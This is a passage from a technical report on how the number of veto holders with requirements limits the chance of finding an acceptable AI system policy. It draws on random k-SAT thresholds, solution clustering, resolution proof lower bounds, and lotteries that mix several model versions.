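The threshold also depends on the form of the requirements. A regulator might object if three named components all come from the same one of two suppliers. This rules out two of the eight combinations, whereas a three-way clause rules out one, so the first-moment bound drops to 2.41. Zakharov proved that requirements of this type also have a limiting threshold. For requirements on three components, the known lower bound is 1.5. With 100 components and ten such requirements from each veto holder, the threshold lies between 15 and 24 veto holders. The threshold applies even though every party wants variety, because no single supplier can satisfy them all.

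Equations leave even less room for a safe policy than clauses do. Suppose each requirement states whether the number of "yes" settings among three named choices must be odd or even. Once two of the choices are set, only one setting of the third satisfies the requirement. Each equation therefore halves the expected number of safe policies, so the first-moment bound is one equation per design choice. *The satisfiability threshold of random linear equations over finite commutative rings* (Gao and Morrison, 2026) quotes a formula for such systems that gives a threshold of about 0.918 equations per design choice. If each veto holder imposes ten equations, the limit for 100 design choices is about nine veto holders, compared with 42 for clauses.

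The threshold is below one because the equations can outnumber the choices in part of the problem. If a design choice appears in only one equation, the developer can always use it to satisfy that equation, so both can be set aside. Repeating this leaves a core in which every choice appears in at least two equations. The system becomes unsolvable when equations outnumber choices in the core, even though the whole problem still has fewer equations than choices.

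Giving each design choice more than two settings does not raise this threshold. With r settings, the number of policies grows to r^N, but only one policy in r satisfies each equation, and the two effects cancel. Harold Connamacher and Michael Molloy conjectured that the same holds for all *uniquely extendable* constraints, in which fixing all but one of the choices leaves exactly one permitted setting for the last. Gao and Morrison proved this for a large class of them in *The satisfiability threshold and solution space of random uniquely extendable constraint satisfaction* (2025), by showing that these constraints can be rewritten as sums. The one exception is when giving every design choice the same setting satisfies every constraint, because the system is then solvable however many constraints there are.

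Some systems fail much earlier. Let each design choice take a value from 0 to 3, with sums wrapping round so that 4 counts as 0. Suppose the coefficients are 1 or 2 and the totals are 0 or 2. The equation x + 2y + 2z = 0 forces x to be even. If three such equations force x, y and z all to be even, a fourth equation, 2x + 2y + 2z = 2, cannot also hold, because it needs x + y + z to be odd.

Gao and Morrison (2026) proved that contradictions of this kind appear once the number of equations reaches the order of N^(3/4). For 100 million design choices, that is about a million equations, or one for every hundred choices. The transition isn't sharp, because the chance of a solution stays strictly between zero and one at any fixed multiple of N^(3/4).

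Achlioptas and several colleagues had found an even simpler flaw in 1997, in random models used to test search algorithms. In these models, each constraint forbids a fixed number of randomly chosen pairs of values for two variables. If that number is large enough, a single constraint can rule out a value of one variable by forbidding every pair that contains it. When several constraints together rule out every value of the same variable this way, the problem has no solution, however loosely the rest of it is constrained.

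For example, suppose each variable has three values, each constraint forbids three of the nine possible pairs of values, and there are as many constraints as variables. A given variable loses all three values with a probability of about 13 in a million, so this hardly ever happens in a problem with 100 variables but happens to about 13 variables in a problem with a million. As the number of variables N grows, almost every problem becomes unsolvable at any fixed density, so these models have no threshold of the k-SAT kind.

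Random k-SAT with k ≥ 2 avoids this flaw because no single clause can forbid a setting outright. But real veto holders may well make flat demands, such as "store no transcripts", which are clauses with k = 1. Two flat demands conflict if they require opposite settings of the same design choice. With N = 100 design choices, 17 random flat demands are about as likely as not to include a conflicting pair. The number of flat demands that can be made before a conflict becomes likely grows only with the square root of N, so a hundred times as many design choices allow only about ten times as many demands.

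## Finding a compliant policy or proving that none exists

A developer can quickly check whether one policy is safe by testing it against each requirement. Finding a safe policy can take far longer. A hundred design choices give about 1.3 × 10^30 policies, and a computer testing a billion per second would need 40 trillion years to test them all. With three-way clauses at a density of 4, a little below the predicted threshold, the expected number of safe policies is about eight million. This is fewer than one in 10^23 policies, so random guessing won't find one.

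For k ≥ 3, no known algorithm solves every k-SAT problem in less than exponential time, so each extra design choice multiplies the worst-case running time by a fixed factor. Random problems are often much easier than the worst ones, and their difficulty seems to depend heavily on how the safe policies are arranged.

### From one mass to separate clusters

Suppose a developer wants to change a running system without breaking any requirement along the way. The developer can change one design choice at a time, as long as every intermediate policy is safe. A *cluster* is a set of safe policies that such moves connect. (Physicists use a looser definition, which also allows moves that change a few choices at once.)

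At low densities, almost all safe policies belong to one big cluster. At the *clustering* transition, this cluster breaks up into exponentially many clusters, each with a tiny share of the safe policies. At the *condensation* transition, a few clusters hold most of the safe policies that remain. In *Gibbs states and the set of solutions of random constraint satisfaction problems*, Krzakala, Montanari and colleagues used the cavity method to predict where these transitions occur.

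| Choices per clause | Clustering | Condensation | Threshold | Clustering as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.38 | 9.547 | 9.93 | 94% |
| 5 | 19.16 | 20.80 | 21.12 | 91% |
| 6 | 36.53 | 43.08 | 43.4 | 84% |

If a policy has 100 design choices and each veto holder adds ten five-way clauses, the safe set would break up at about 192 veto holders, condense at 208 and disappear at 211.

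*Random subcubes as a toy model for constraint satisfaction problems* (Mora and Zdeborová, 2007) shows why a few clusters end up dominating. The model leaves out the clauses and draws 2^((1−α)N) clusters directly. Each cluster freezes each design choice with probability p, to "yes" or "no" with equal chance, and otherwise leaves it free. A policy is safe if it belongs to at least one cluster. The parameter α corresponds to the density, scaled so that the last clusters vanish at α = 1.

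With N = 100 and p = 0.8, an average cluster leaves 20 choices free. Below α = log₂(2 − p), or about 0.26, there are so many overlapping clusters that almost every policy is safe. At α = 0.5 there are 2^50 clusters, and two typical ones freeze about 32 choices in opposite ways, so a developer must change at least those 32 choices to move from one to the other.

Condensation occurs at α = p/(2 − p) + log₂(2 − p), or 0.93. At α = 0.95, only 32 clusters remain. By chance, the largest will have about 28 free choices, compared with an average of 20. Each free choice doubles the size of a cluster, so the largest contains 256 times as many policies as a cluster with 20. One or two clusters therefore contain most of the safe set.

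The free choices within a k-SAT cluster can depend on one another, unlike those in the toy model. Even so, Mora and Zdeborová found that the toy model gives the same distribution of cluster sizes as the cavity method when k is large and the density is close to the threshold.

### What clusters mean for changing a policy

Mathematicians have proved much of this picture for large k. Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan (2008), in *Algorithmic Barriers from Phase Transitions*, showed that the safe set is *shattered* into exponentially many regions that lie far apart at densities from about 2^k ln k/k almost up to 2^k ln 2. Anyone who moves between two regions one choice at a time must pass through a policy that violates a number of clauses proportional to N.

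They also showed that in a typical safe policy at these densities, nearly every design choice is *rigid*, meaning that any safe policy with the opposite setting also differs in at least a fixed fraction of all the other choices. If storing transcripts were a rigid choice and a court ordered the hospital to stop, the hospital would have to redesign much of its chatbot. It could not stay compliant while making the changes gradually.

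Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Variable Connectivity in Random k-SAT*, located these changes much more precisely. They wrote the density as

α = (2^k/k) × (ln k + ln ln k + c)

and proved the following for large k, apart from corrections to c that vanish as k grows.

| Value of c | Typical safe policies |
|---|---|
| Below 0.871 | An efficient algorithm can join two of them by single changes, with every intermediate policy safe |
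| 0.871 to 0.962 | Nobody has proved where the large connected mass ends or where shattering begins |
| 0.962 to 1 | The safe set is shattered, but the developer can still reverse any one choice with a few safe changes |
| Above 1 | The safe set is shattered and nearly every choice is rigid |

"A few" here means a number that grows only with the logarithm of N. The results on shattering and rigidity hold up to a density of 2^k(ln 2 − 1/ln k). For k = 10 this limit is 265, but shattering starts at a density of about 420 according to the formula, so the theorem does not cover ten-way clauses. Wang and colleagues developed the proofs with substantial help from AI, whose work they directed and reviewed.

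### How far efficient search reaches

An algorithm counts as *efficient* here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of N. One very simple efficient method sets design choices at random, except that when a clause has only one way left to be met, it takes that way. This works up to a density of order 2^k/k. *A Better Algorithm for Random k-SAT* (2009) introduced Amin Coja-Oghlan's algorithm Fix, which almost always finds a solution up to a density of

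(1 − ε_k) × 2^k ln k/k

where ε_k vanishes as k grows. For large k, nobody has proved that an efficient algorithm can succeed at densities larger than this by a constant factor. But solutions exist almost up to 2^k ln 2. To leading order, the share of the solvable range that efficient search covers is therefore

ln k/(k ln 2)

which is 33% for k = 10 and 22% for k = 20. With 100 design choices and ten ten-way clauses from each veto holder, efficient search would reach about 2,360 veto holders, while safe policies would exist up to about 7,100.

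These percentages are asymptotic and could be far off for clauses of realistic length. For k = 10, including the terms ln ln k + 0.871 from Wang and colleagues' formula raises the clustering density from 33% to 58% of the threshold. For k = 6, the leading-order ratio is 43%, but Krzakala and colleagues predict clustering at 84% of the threshold. Search may also keep working above the clustering density. Krzakala and colleagues cite experimental evidence that some methods work up to the condensation transition and that one, survey propagation, may work beyond it.

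Exponential-time algorithms can be faster than trying every policy, but not by much when k is large. *Faster Random k-CNF Satisfiability* (2019) describes a method that starts from a random policy, then repeatedly picks a violated clause and changes one of its choices. The paper also cites an algorithm by Gregory Valiant that runs in time 2 to the power N(1 − c ln k/k) at the threshold, for some constant c. The reduction in the exponent shrinks towards zero as clauses get longer.

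The toy model offers one explanation for why search gets stuck. Suppose an algorithm fixes one design choice at a time, following estimates of how often each setting occurs among the remaining safe policies. Each decision removes clusters, and after the algorithm has fixed a fraction t of the choices, the remaining problem behaves as if α had risen to

(α − t log₂(2 − p))/(1 − t)

In the example with p = 0.8 and α = 0.5, condensation begins after about 64 of the 100 choices, and the remaining choices then depend strongly on one another. The algorithm would still succeed with perfect estimates, but Mora and Zdeborová expect practical estimates to be accurate only while very many clusters remain.

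### A barrier for a large class of algorithms

Bresler and Huang (2021), in *The Algorithmic Phase Transition of Random k-SAT for Low Degree Polynomials*, proved that a class of algorithms fails at densities above about 4.911 × 2^k ln k/k. An algorithm in this class encodes the list of clauses as zeros and ones and computes a polynomial in them for each design choice. A result of at least 1 means "yes", a result of at most −1 means "no", and anything in between is an error. The theorem covers polynomials of degree up to a constant times N/ln N. The class includes methods that set each choice by looking only at nearby clauses, versions of belief and survey propagation run for a limited number of rounds, and the algorithm Fix.

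These algorithms are *stable*, meaning that a small change to the clauses usually changes the output only a little. Bresler and Huang take one random problem and gradually replace its clauses until it has become a different problem. A stable algorithm's output changes in small steps as they do this. If the algorithm kept succeeding, they could pick several of its solutions whose similarities to one another follow a certain pattern. But they show that solutions with this pattern almost certainly don't exist, an obstacle called an *overlap gap*.

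The theorem still applies if an algorithm gets a small fraction of the settings wrong and violates a small fraction of the clauses. However, it only rules out algorithms that succeed with probability very close to one. For algorithms that look only at nearby clauses, Bresler and Huang also rule out much smaller chances of success. Because of the constant 4.911, the density in the theorem is below the threshold, to leading order, only when k is at least 22, so the theorem does not cover search in the solvable range for shorter clauses.

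An efficient algorithm outside the class might still succeed. *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (2025) mentions a known exception, the odd-or-even equations from the previous section. Their solutions can lie in separate clusters, yet Gaussian elimination, which solves equations by removing one unknown at a time, always finds one efficiently. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) cites other problems that are easy despite an overlap gap. Separated clusters are therefore good evidence that particular methods will fail, but not proof that every method will.

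### Drawing a fair sample

A search algorithm may keep finding policies from one unusual part of the safe set. To learn what safe policies usually look like, such as how many store transcripts, veto holders need a *sampler*, which picks each safe policy with nearly equal probability.

*Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (He, Li and Yang, 2026) proves that an efficient sampler exists for densities up to 2^k/k^16 when k is at least 2^20. Its running time grows only slightly faster than N². A 2025 algorithm by Chen, Lonkar and co-authors already worked at densities up to 2^k divided by some power of k, but the power of N in its running time increased with k and with the density. The new theorem applies only when each clause names more than a million design choices, and no regulator will write such clauses. He, Li and Yang say they did not try to optimise the theorem's constants.

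Mathematicians have proved much less for short clauses. *The random k-SAT Gibbs uniqueness threshold revisited* confirms the physicists' formula for the typical number of solutions, to leading exponential order, up to densities of about 0.45 for k = 3, 0.31 for k = 4 and 0.25 for k = 5. With 100 design choices and ten three-way clauses from each veto holder, this result covers up to four veto holders, while the threshold allows roughly 42.

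### Proving that requirements conflict

A developer who finds a safe policy can show it to each veto holder to check. If the safe set is empty, the developer needs a proof that rules out every policy. *Resolution* is a standard way to write such proofs. It takes two clauses that contain opposite settings of one design choice, drops those settings, and combines the rest into a new clause. The proof is complete when it reaches an empty clause, which no policy can satisfy.

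The four requirements in the hospital example conflict, and resolution shows this in three steps:

1. The regulator's clause is "no dose answers, or stored transcripts", and the data protection officer's is "no dose answers, or no stored transcripts". Together they give "no dose answers".
2. The patients' clause is "dose answers, or a pharmacist on call", and the head pharmacist's is "dose answers, or no pharmacist on call". Together they give "dose answers".
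3. The two results contradict each other, which leaves the empty clause.

Large random problems have no such short proofs. In the 1980s, Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that resolution needs exponentially many steps for random k-SAT with k ≥ 3 above the threshold. In *Revisiting the Average Case Complexity of Multilevel Syllogistic*, Ericson (2026) checked a version of the theorem in Lean. In this version, at densities of 0.7 × 2^k and above, the requirements almost surely conflict and every resolution proof of this has at least (1 + ε)^N steps, for some ε > 0. For three-way clauses the density is 5.6, or 56 veto holders with ten clauses each when N = 100.

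*Metamathematics of Resolution Lower Bounds* (2024) explains the argument in modern terms. Each clause in a proof has a count, which is the smallest number of original requirements that together imply it. The count is at most one for an original requirement and very large for the empty clause that ends the proof, because any small group of random requirements can be met together. When a resolution step combines two clauses, the new clause's count is at most the sum of theirs, so some clause in the proof has an intermediate count. Many design choices appear only once among the requirements behind that clause, and the clause must contain all of them. Every proof therefore contains a very long clause. A proof also cannot be short, because fixing some design choices at random would then remove all its long clauses and leave a proof without any, which is impossible.

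This means a mediator may find nobody in particular to blame. In the hospital, the mediator can name four requirements that cannot all hold, but in a large random problem, even a group of requirements as large as some fixed fraction of N will usually be consistent. The conflict appears only when far more requirements are combined.

Exponentially long proofs are also a problem for the kind of verifier that Skalse and colleagues propose, which has to produce a certificate that others can audit, because they would take too long to write and read. An ordinary SAT solver, a program that searches for solutions to k-SAT problems, would not avoid this. *How to refute a random CSP* (2015) notes that when most such solvers report that no solution exists, the record of their search amounts to a resolution proof. The verifier may therefore have to report that it has found neither a safe policy nor a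 proof that none exists. Veto holders shouldn't treat that report as evidence of a conflict without knowing how good the search was.

The first-moment bound can't replace a proof, because it describes random lists of requirements and the verifier has to certify one particular list.

### Proofs beyond resolution

Other kinds of proof can be much shorter when there are many more requirements. *Spectral methods* turn the clauses into a matrix and use its eigenvalues to calculate an upper limit on how many clauses any policy can meet. For three-way clauses, they work efficiently once the number of clauses is slightly above N^1.5. With 10,000 design choices, N^1.5 is a million, but the requirements almost surely conflict above the threshold of about 43,000 clauses. Between those two numbers, nobody knows an efficient way to prove that they conflict. *Short Propositional Refutations for Dense Random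 3CNF Formulas* (2011) reports that resolution proofs remain exponentially long throughout almost all of this range.

Uriel Feige conjectured that no efficient method can certify a conflict at any constant density. *Certifying solution geometry in random CSPs* (2021) describes the conjecture as widely believed. If it is true, changing a verifier's proof system won't let it certify such conflicts efficiently in large random sets of requirements.

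*Strongly Refuting Random CSPs Below the Spectral Threshold* (Raghavendra, Rao and Schramm, 2016) shows that spending more time does help with odd-or-even equations. Gaussian elimination can show that the equations can't all hold, but a developer may also want to know whether some policy comes close to satisfying them all. For equations on three choices, the paper's algorithm certifies that no policy satisfies more than a certain share of them. It works at a density of about N^((1−δ)/2) and takes time of about e^(N^δ), for any δ from 0 up to 1. A larger δ makes the algorithm slower but lets it work with fewer equations.

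### Why practical requirements may be easier

Modern SAT solvers can handle practical formulas far too large for exhaustive search, which is a fair objection to applying the results above directly to AI policies.

Random formulas are hard partly because they have little structure that an algorithm can use. Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan point out that the clauses around a typical design choice form a tree, with no short loops, so every small part of the problem looks easy. As the density rises, the choices also appear in more similar numbers of clauses, so an algorithm has less reason to start with one rather than another.

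Requirements written by people usually have more structure than random ones. For example, a privacy rule and an audit rule may both concern transcripts but not the chatbot's tone. If the hospital's four conflicting clauses were part of a list about 10,000 design choices, proving the conflict would still take three steps. The theorem of Chvátal and Szemerédi doesn't apply to such a list, because it concerns typical random lists, which almost never contain so small a conflict. When requirements overlap little enough, the Moser–Tardos algorithm quickly finds a policy that meets them all.

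The theorem is also weak for small problems. In the version that Ericson checked, the explicit lower bound on proof length is less than one step for 100 design choices, even with the most favourable constants. A solver may well settle such a problem in practice.

Designed requirements aren't always easy, though. Random k-SAT is hard only on average, and a list someone wrote for good reasons could in principle be as hard as the worst case. Difficulty also depends on the method. Odd-or-even requirements are easy for a verifier that treats them as equations, but one that works clause by clause may not detect the pattern. A developer can still write the requirements as clauses and run a solver. If it finishes, its answer holds for that list, however hard random formulas are on average.

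## Mixing several versions of a system

A developer can run more than one policy at a time. Companies already send each request to a randomly chosen version when they compare versions of a product or release a new one in stages. A *lottery* does this with m versions and gives each a fixed share of the requests. It can satisfy all the veto holders even when no single version would.

Teh and Goldberg give the example of a chatbot with a strict version and a lenient one.

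| | Harmful replies to risky prompts | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Strict version | 0.2% | 12% |
| Lenient version | 1% | 2% |
| Two thirds strict, one third lenient | 0.47% | 8.7% |
| Limit | 0.5% (safety team) | 9% (hospital) |

The strict version exceeds the hospital's limit and the lenient version exceeds the safety team's, but the two-to-one mixture meets both, as does any mixture with a strict share between 62.5% and 70%. If a regulator also capped harmful replies at 0.3%, at least 87.5% of conversations would have to go to the strict version. The hospital's limit allows at most 70%, so no mixture would meet all three limits.

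A new version that fails a limit itself could still make the project acceptable to everyone. Suppose the developer builds one that gives harmful replies to 0.4% of risky prompts and refuses 4% of harmless requests. The regulator would reject this version if it were used alone. Mixing it equally with the strict version gives rates of 0.3% and 8%, which everyone accepts.

### Half-spaces of lotteries

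In the model of Choo and colleagues, each veto holder gives every version a score between 0 and 1, and accepts a lottery if its average score, weighted by each version's share, is at least the veto holder's threshold. The model is exact for requirements on average rates, such as refusal rates, because a mixture's rate is the weighted average of its versions' rates.

A version's *margin* for a veto holder is its score minus that veto holder's threshold. A veto holder accepts a single version if the margin is at least zero, and a lottery if the weighted average of the margins is at least zero. With three versions, the possible lotteries fill a triangle whose corners are the single versions. For each veto holder, a straight line across the triangle separates the lotteries they accept from those they reject. With more versions, the line becomes a flat boundary called a *hyperplane*, and each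 side of it is a *half-space*.

Choo and colleagues illustrate this with three versions and three veto holders. The last column shows the average scores for a lottery with shares of 25%, 60% and 15%.

| Veto holder | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Threshold | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

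Every version falls below somebody's threshold, but the lottery meets all three thresholds. Once the developer knows the half-spaces, linear programming can efficiently find an acceptable lottery or show that none exists. This is much easier than searching for a policy that meets a long list of clauses, because shares, unlike design choices, can vary continuously.

### Wendel's theorem

Three random points on a circle all lie on some common half of it with probability 3/4. Wendel (1962), in *A Problem in Geometric Probability*, found the general formula. Take N random vectors in d dimensions, each as likely to point one way as the opposite way, and suppose that any d of them are linearly independent. The probability that all N lie on one side of some hyperplane through the origin is

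2^−(N−1) × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. *Counting the Faces of Randomly-Projected Hypercubes and Orthants, with Applications* (2008) gives a simpler reading: it is the chance of at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

The formula doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths or how their directions are distributed, as long as opposite directions are equally likely. Keeping or reversing each of the N vectors gives 2^N sign patterns. The number of these patterns that put all the vectors on one side of some hyperplane is always the same. *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls* (2026) proves this by moving the vectors gradually from one arrangement to another. The count could change only when d of the vectors become linearly dependent, and the proof shows that it is the same before and after.

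### The chance that some lottery is acceptable

Wendel's theorem doesn't apply directly to lotteries because it allows negative weights, and a developer can't send a negative share of requests to a version. The following calculation, which is this report's own, requires the weights to be nonnegative. It assumes that the margins are independent, symmetric about zero and continuously distributed.

Treat the m weights as a point in m-dimensional space. Each veto holder's condition holds on one side of a hyperplane through the origin, and so does the condition that a given weight isn't negative. Together these n + m hyperplanes divide the space into

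2 × [C(n+m−1, 0) + C(n+m−1, 1) + … + C(n+m−1, m−1)]

regions. Each region lies on a particular combination of sides, out of 2^(n+m) conceivable combinations. An acceptable lottery exists if the combination that meets every condition has a region, since the developer can rescale any point in it until the weights add up to one.

Reversing the sign of all of one veto holder's margins swaps the two sides of that veto holder's hyperplane. Reversing all the margins for one version has the same effect as reversing the sign of its weight. Neither change makes the table of margins more or less likely, so every combination of sides has the same chance of having a region. Dividing the number of regions by the number of combinations gives

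P(some lottery is acceptable) = 2^−(n+m−1) × [C(n+m−1, 0) + … + C(n+m−1, m−1)]

This is the chance of at most m − 1 heads in n + m − 1 tosses. When there are as many veto holders as versions, it is exactly one half.

The second column below shows the formula's results for ten versions. The last column applies the earlier formula for independent vetoes, also to ten versions. It uses an acceptance probability of 0.5 because a margin symmetric about zero is positive half the time.

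| Veto holders | Some lottery is acceptable | Some single version is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 27% |
| 10 | 50% | 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 0.001% |

Doubling the number of versions raises the break-even point by one veto holder if the developer must choose a single version, but doubles it if the developer can mix them. With single versions, the break-even point is log₂ m, or about 3.3 veto holders for ten versions and 10 for 1,024. With lotteries, the chance reaches one half when there are as many veto holders as versions. Few developers could maintain a thousand versions with unrelated margins, though, and slight variants of one system would raise the break-even point much less.

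The chance of satisfying every veto holder falls gradually when there are few versions to mix. With ten versions, it drops from 99% to 1% as the number of veto holders rises from about two to 23. With a hundred versions, the same drop happens between about 70 and 136 veto holders, a narrower range relative to its midpoint.

### When the margins are not independent

Full independence is not necessary. *A refinement of the Sylvester problem* (2025) states Wendel's formula for vectors that may depend on one another, provided that reversing any of them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The calculation for lotteries likewise needs only that the joint distribution of the margins stays the same after reversing the signs of all of one party's margins or all the margins for one version.

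This condition fails because a party measures every version against the same threshold, so a high threshold lowers all its margins. Suppose a party's ten scores and its threshold are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The threshold is the largest of these eleven numbers with probability 1/11, and the party then rejects every version and every lottery. If the margins were independent, the probability of rejecting all ten versions would be only 1/1,024. With five such parties, the probability that some lottery is acceptable to all of them is at most (10/11)^5, or 62%, while the formula gives 91%.

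The formula can also be too pessimistic. If a hundred parties each cap the rate of either harmful replies or refusals, only the strictest cap on each matters. The random model better fits customers who each test the versions on their own private data.

Ties matter less. Scores often take only a few values, which can make vectors linearly dependent. *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin* (2023) shows that for a large class of symmetric distributions, including discrete ones, this dependence changes Wendel's probability only by an exponentially small amount. That result allows negative weights, which lotteries can't have, so it suggests but doesn't prove that ties have little effect for lotteries.

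### Restrictions on the shares

A developer may not be free to split requests among the versions in any proportion. For example, a rule for staged releases might require that an older version always handle at least as many requests as a newer one. To estimate how much harder such a rule makes it to satisfy every veto holder, we need to measure how much it restricts the choice of shares.

The weights that obey the rule form a *convex cone*, a set that contains all sums and all non-negative multiples of its points. *Living on the Edge* (Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues, 2013) measures the size of a cone by its *statistical dimension*. To compute it, one draws a point whose coordinates are independent standard normal numbers, finds the nearest point in the cone, and squares that point's distance from the origin. The statistical dimension is the average of this square over many draws. A plane has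 statistical dimension 2, the same as its ordinary dimension. A half-line has ½, because half of the draws are nearest to its end at the origin and so contribute zero. The cone of all non-negative weights for m versions has m/2, or ½ for each weight.

Amelunxen and colleagues proved that if one cone in d dimensions is fixed and another is rotated at random, they probably share a direction when their statistical dimensions sum to more than d, and probably don't when the sum is less than d. The change happens as the sum moves through a range of about √d.

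For lotteries, write the m weights and the n average margins that result from them as one list of n + m numbers. The possible lists form an m-dimensional subspace, because the weights determine the margins. A list describes an acceptable lottery if the weights obey the rules and no average margin is negative. If δ is the statistical dimension of the permitted weights, the cone of acceptable lists has statistical dimension δ + n/2. The transition should therefore occur when

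m + δ + n/2 = n + m

which means n = 2δ. With normally distributed margins the subspace isn't rotated quite uniformly, so this step is an approximation. When the developer can choose any shares, δ is m/2 and the estimate is n = m, which agrees with the exact formula.

The rule for staged releases can remove most of the benefit of mixing, even though it seems like a harmless precaution. Under this rule, δ is only half of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. The estimated transition is at 2.9 veto holders for ten versions and 5.2 for a hundred, compared with ten and a hundred without the rule. For ten versions with independent normal margins, an exact count gives a 64% chance of an acceptable lottery with two veto holders and 47% with three.

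Requirements for exact equality also use up a lot of room. Suppose a party insists that the average refusal rate be the same in English and in Spanish. The weighted difference must then be zero, which is a single point, whereas a limit would allow a half-line. A full line has statistical dimension 1, a half-line ½ and a point 0, so each equality uses up as much room as two limits. With ten versions and no other veto holders, five random equalities have a 50% chance of ruling out every lottery.

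The theorem's guarantees are too loose for menus this short. It gives 99% certainty about the outcome only if the sum of the statistical dimensions differs from d by almost 7√d. With ten versions and ten veto holders, d is 20, so the difference would have to be about 31, which is impossible. The theorem is more useful for locating the transition when the exact probability is hard to calculate.

### A few veto holders explain the conflict

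After the regulator joined the safety team and the hospital, no lottery was acceptable to all three. The regulator and the hospital alone caused this conflict, because no share for the strict version was acceptable to both. With only two versions, every conflict involves either a single party that rejects all lotteries or a pair that has no acceptable lottery in common.

*Helly's theorem* extends this to more versions. If a finite collection of convex sets in d dimensions has no point in common, then some d + 1 or fewer of them already have no point in common. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) The shares of m versions add up to one, so the lotteries form a space of m − 1 dimensions. If no lottery satisfies every veto holder, then some group of m or fewer veto holders already has no lottery that satisfies all its members. A developer with three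 versions and 500 veto holders can therefore demonstrate any such conflict with at most three of the veto holders.

The conflict can require all m, as an example from Teh and Goldberg shows for four versions:

- One party wants versions 1 and 2 to handle at least 60% of requests between them.
- Another wants the same of versions 1 and 3.
- Another wants the same of versions 2 and 3.
- The last party wants version 4 to handle at least 30%.

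Adding the first three conditions counts each of versions 1, 2 and 3 twice, so together these versions must handle at least 90% of requests, which leaves at most 10% for version 4. Yet any three of the four parties can agree. If the third party drops out, for instance, the developer can send 70% of requests to version 1 and 30% to version 4.

Once the half-spaces are known, the developer can find such a group by removing one party at a time, leaving it out if the rest still conflict and putting it back if they don't. This takes at most n runs of a linear program. Mediators have no comparable guarantee for long lists of random clauses.

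Helly's theorem doesn't guarantee that satisfying those m parties would satisfy everyone else, because another group may conflict too. A developer who can't resolve every conflict may have to settle for the lottery that the fewest parties reject.

### How many questions the developer must ask

Developers rarely know the scores and thresholds in advance. A customer may refuse to share its private test data, and a regulator's standard may exist only as legal text. But each party can say whether a proposed lottery is acceptable. Choo and colleagues count how many such questions a developer needs to ask.

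Suppose the developer doesn't know the hospital's limit on refusals. The hospital accepts the lenient version and rejects the strict one, so its limit lies between them. When asked about mixtures, it accepts a strict share of 50%, rejects 75% and accepts 62.5%. Each answer halves the remaining range, which closes in on the turning point at 70%. With m versions, m − 1 such turning points determine the whole half-space. If all scores and thresholds are multiples of ε, learning one party's half-space takes on the order of m log(1/ε) questions.

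The developer could do this for all n parties, but many of their requirements may not matter. With Choo and colleagues' deterministic algorithm, the developer proposes a lottery, asks the parties about it, and learns a half-space only when someone objects. The developer then proposes a lottery that meets all the requirements learned so far. In the worst case, this still takes on the order of n² + nm log(1/ε) questions.

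Their randomised algorithm does better when there are few versions and many parties. It learns the half-spaces of a small random sample of parties, finds a lottery that those parties accept, and asks everyone about it. Parties who object become more likely to enter the next sample. Because a small group always determines the answer, repeated objections soon bring that group into the sample. With m versions and n parties, the expected number of half-spaces the algorithm must learn is at most on the order of m³ log n. For three versions and 10,000 parties, m³ ln n is about 250, though the number learned also depends on a constant factor.

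Any correct algorithm must ask a number of questions that grows at least in proportion to n, because a party that nobody asked might object. The dependence on log(1/ε) is also unavoidable. If one party demands a strict share of at least t and another demands at most t, only one lottery works, and no finite number of yes-or-no answers can identify an arbitrary real number t exactly.

These counts assume that every answer is correct. Teh and Goldberg point out that when errors are random and independent, the developer can repeat each question and take the majority answer. Repetition doesn't help with a reviewer who makes the same mistake every time.

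### Outright prohibitions

Mixing works by averaging, so it doesn't help satisfy a party that forbids an act outright rather than limiting its average rate. If the regulator ruled that the chatbot must never give a harmful reply, both versions would break the rule, and so would every mixture of them. In the model, such a party's threshold equals the highest score it can give, so it accepts a lottery only if it permits every version with a positive share.

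The hospital from the first example had three policies, and each of three veto holders objected to a different one. If each of them would tolerate the policy they dislike for a third of requests, an even three-way lottery would satisfy everyone. But if the data protection officer forbids policy B outright, policies A and C must handle all the requests. The other two veto holders each tolerate one of those policies for at most a third of requests, so no acceptable policy is left for the remaining third.

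If every veto holder's requirements are outright prohibitions, an acceptable lottery exists only if some single version is acceptable to everyone. The last column of the table for ten versions then applies, and with 20 veto holders the chance is 0.001% instead of 3%. Prohibitions from even one veto holder can greatly reduce the chance. Suppose one of ten veto holders forbids five of the ten versions outright and has no other requirement. The other nine must then agree on a mixture of the remaining five, and the chance of an acceptable mixture falls from 50% to 13%.

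Many legal and ethical rules are of this kind, and the model of hard requirements was meant for them. The developer would therefore benefit from asking whether a veto holder limits a rate or forbids an act before building more versions to mix.

A party may also object to the randomisation itself. Teh and Goldberg note that the half-space model leaves out parties who care about the variance or distribution of outcomes as well as the average. A hospital might find both the strict and the lenient chatbot tolerable, but refuse to let chance decide which of two patients with the same question gets an answer.

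## Correlation among veto holders

With a million policies and veto holders who each accept a policy with probability 0.9, the break-even number n* is 132 if they decide independently. If their decisions are correlated, two veto holders can leave no policy on the list, or nine million can leave at least one, with the average acceptance probability still at 0.9. The outcome depends on whether the veto holders see the same merits in a policy, differ in how strict they are, or want opposite things. The calculations below for the list of 2^20 policies are this report's own.

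### Policies that are better for everyone

Some policies have fewer faults than others, so every veto holder is more likely to accept them. Give each policy its own acceptance probability q, and let the veto holders decide independently of one another given q. A convenient distribution for q is Beta(9,1), which has density 9q⁸ between 0 and 1 and an average of 0.9. A policy drawn from it survives n veto holders with probability

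∫ qⁿ × 9q⁸ dq = 9/(9 + n)

instead of 0.9ⁿ.

| Veto holders | Expected safe policies if q is always 0.9 | Expected safe policies if q varies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 366,000 | 497,000 |
| 132 | 0.96 | 66,900 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 9,350 |
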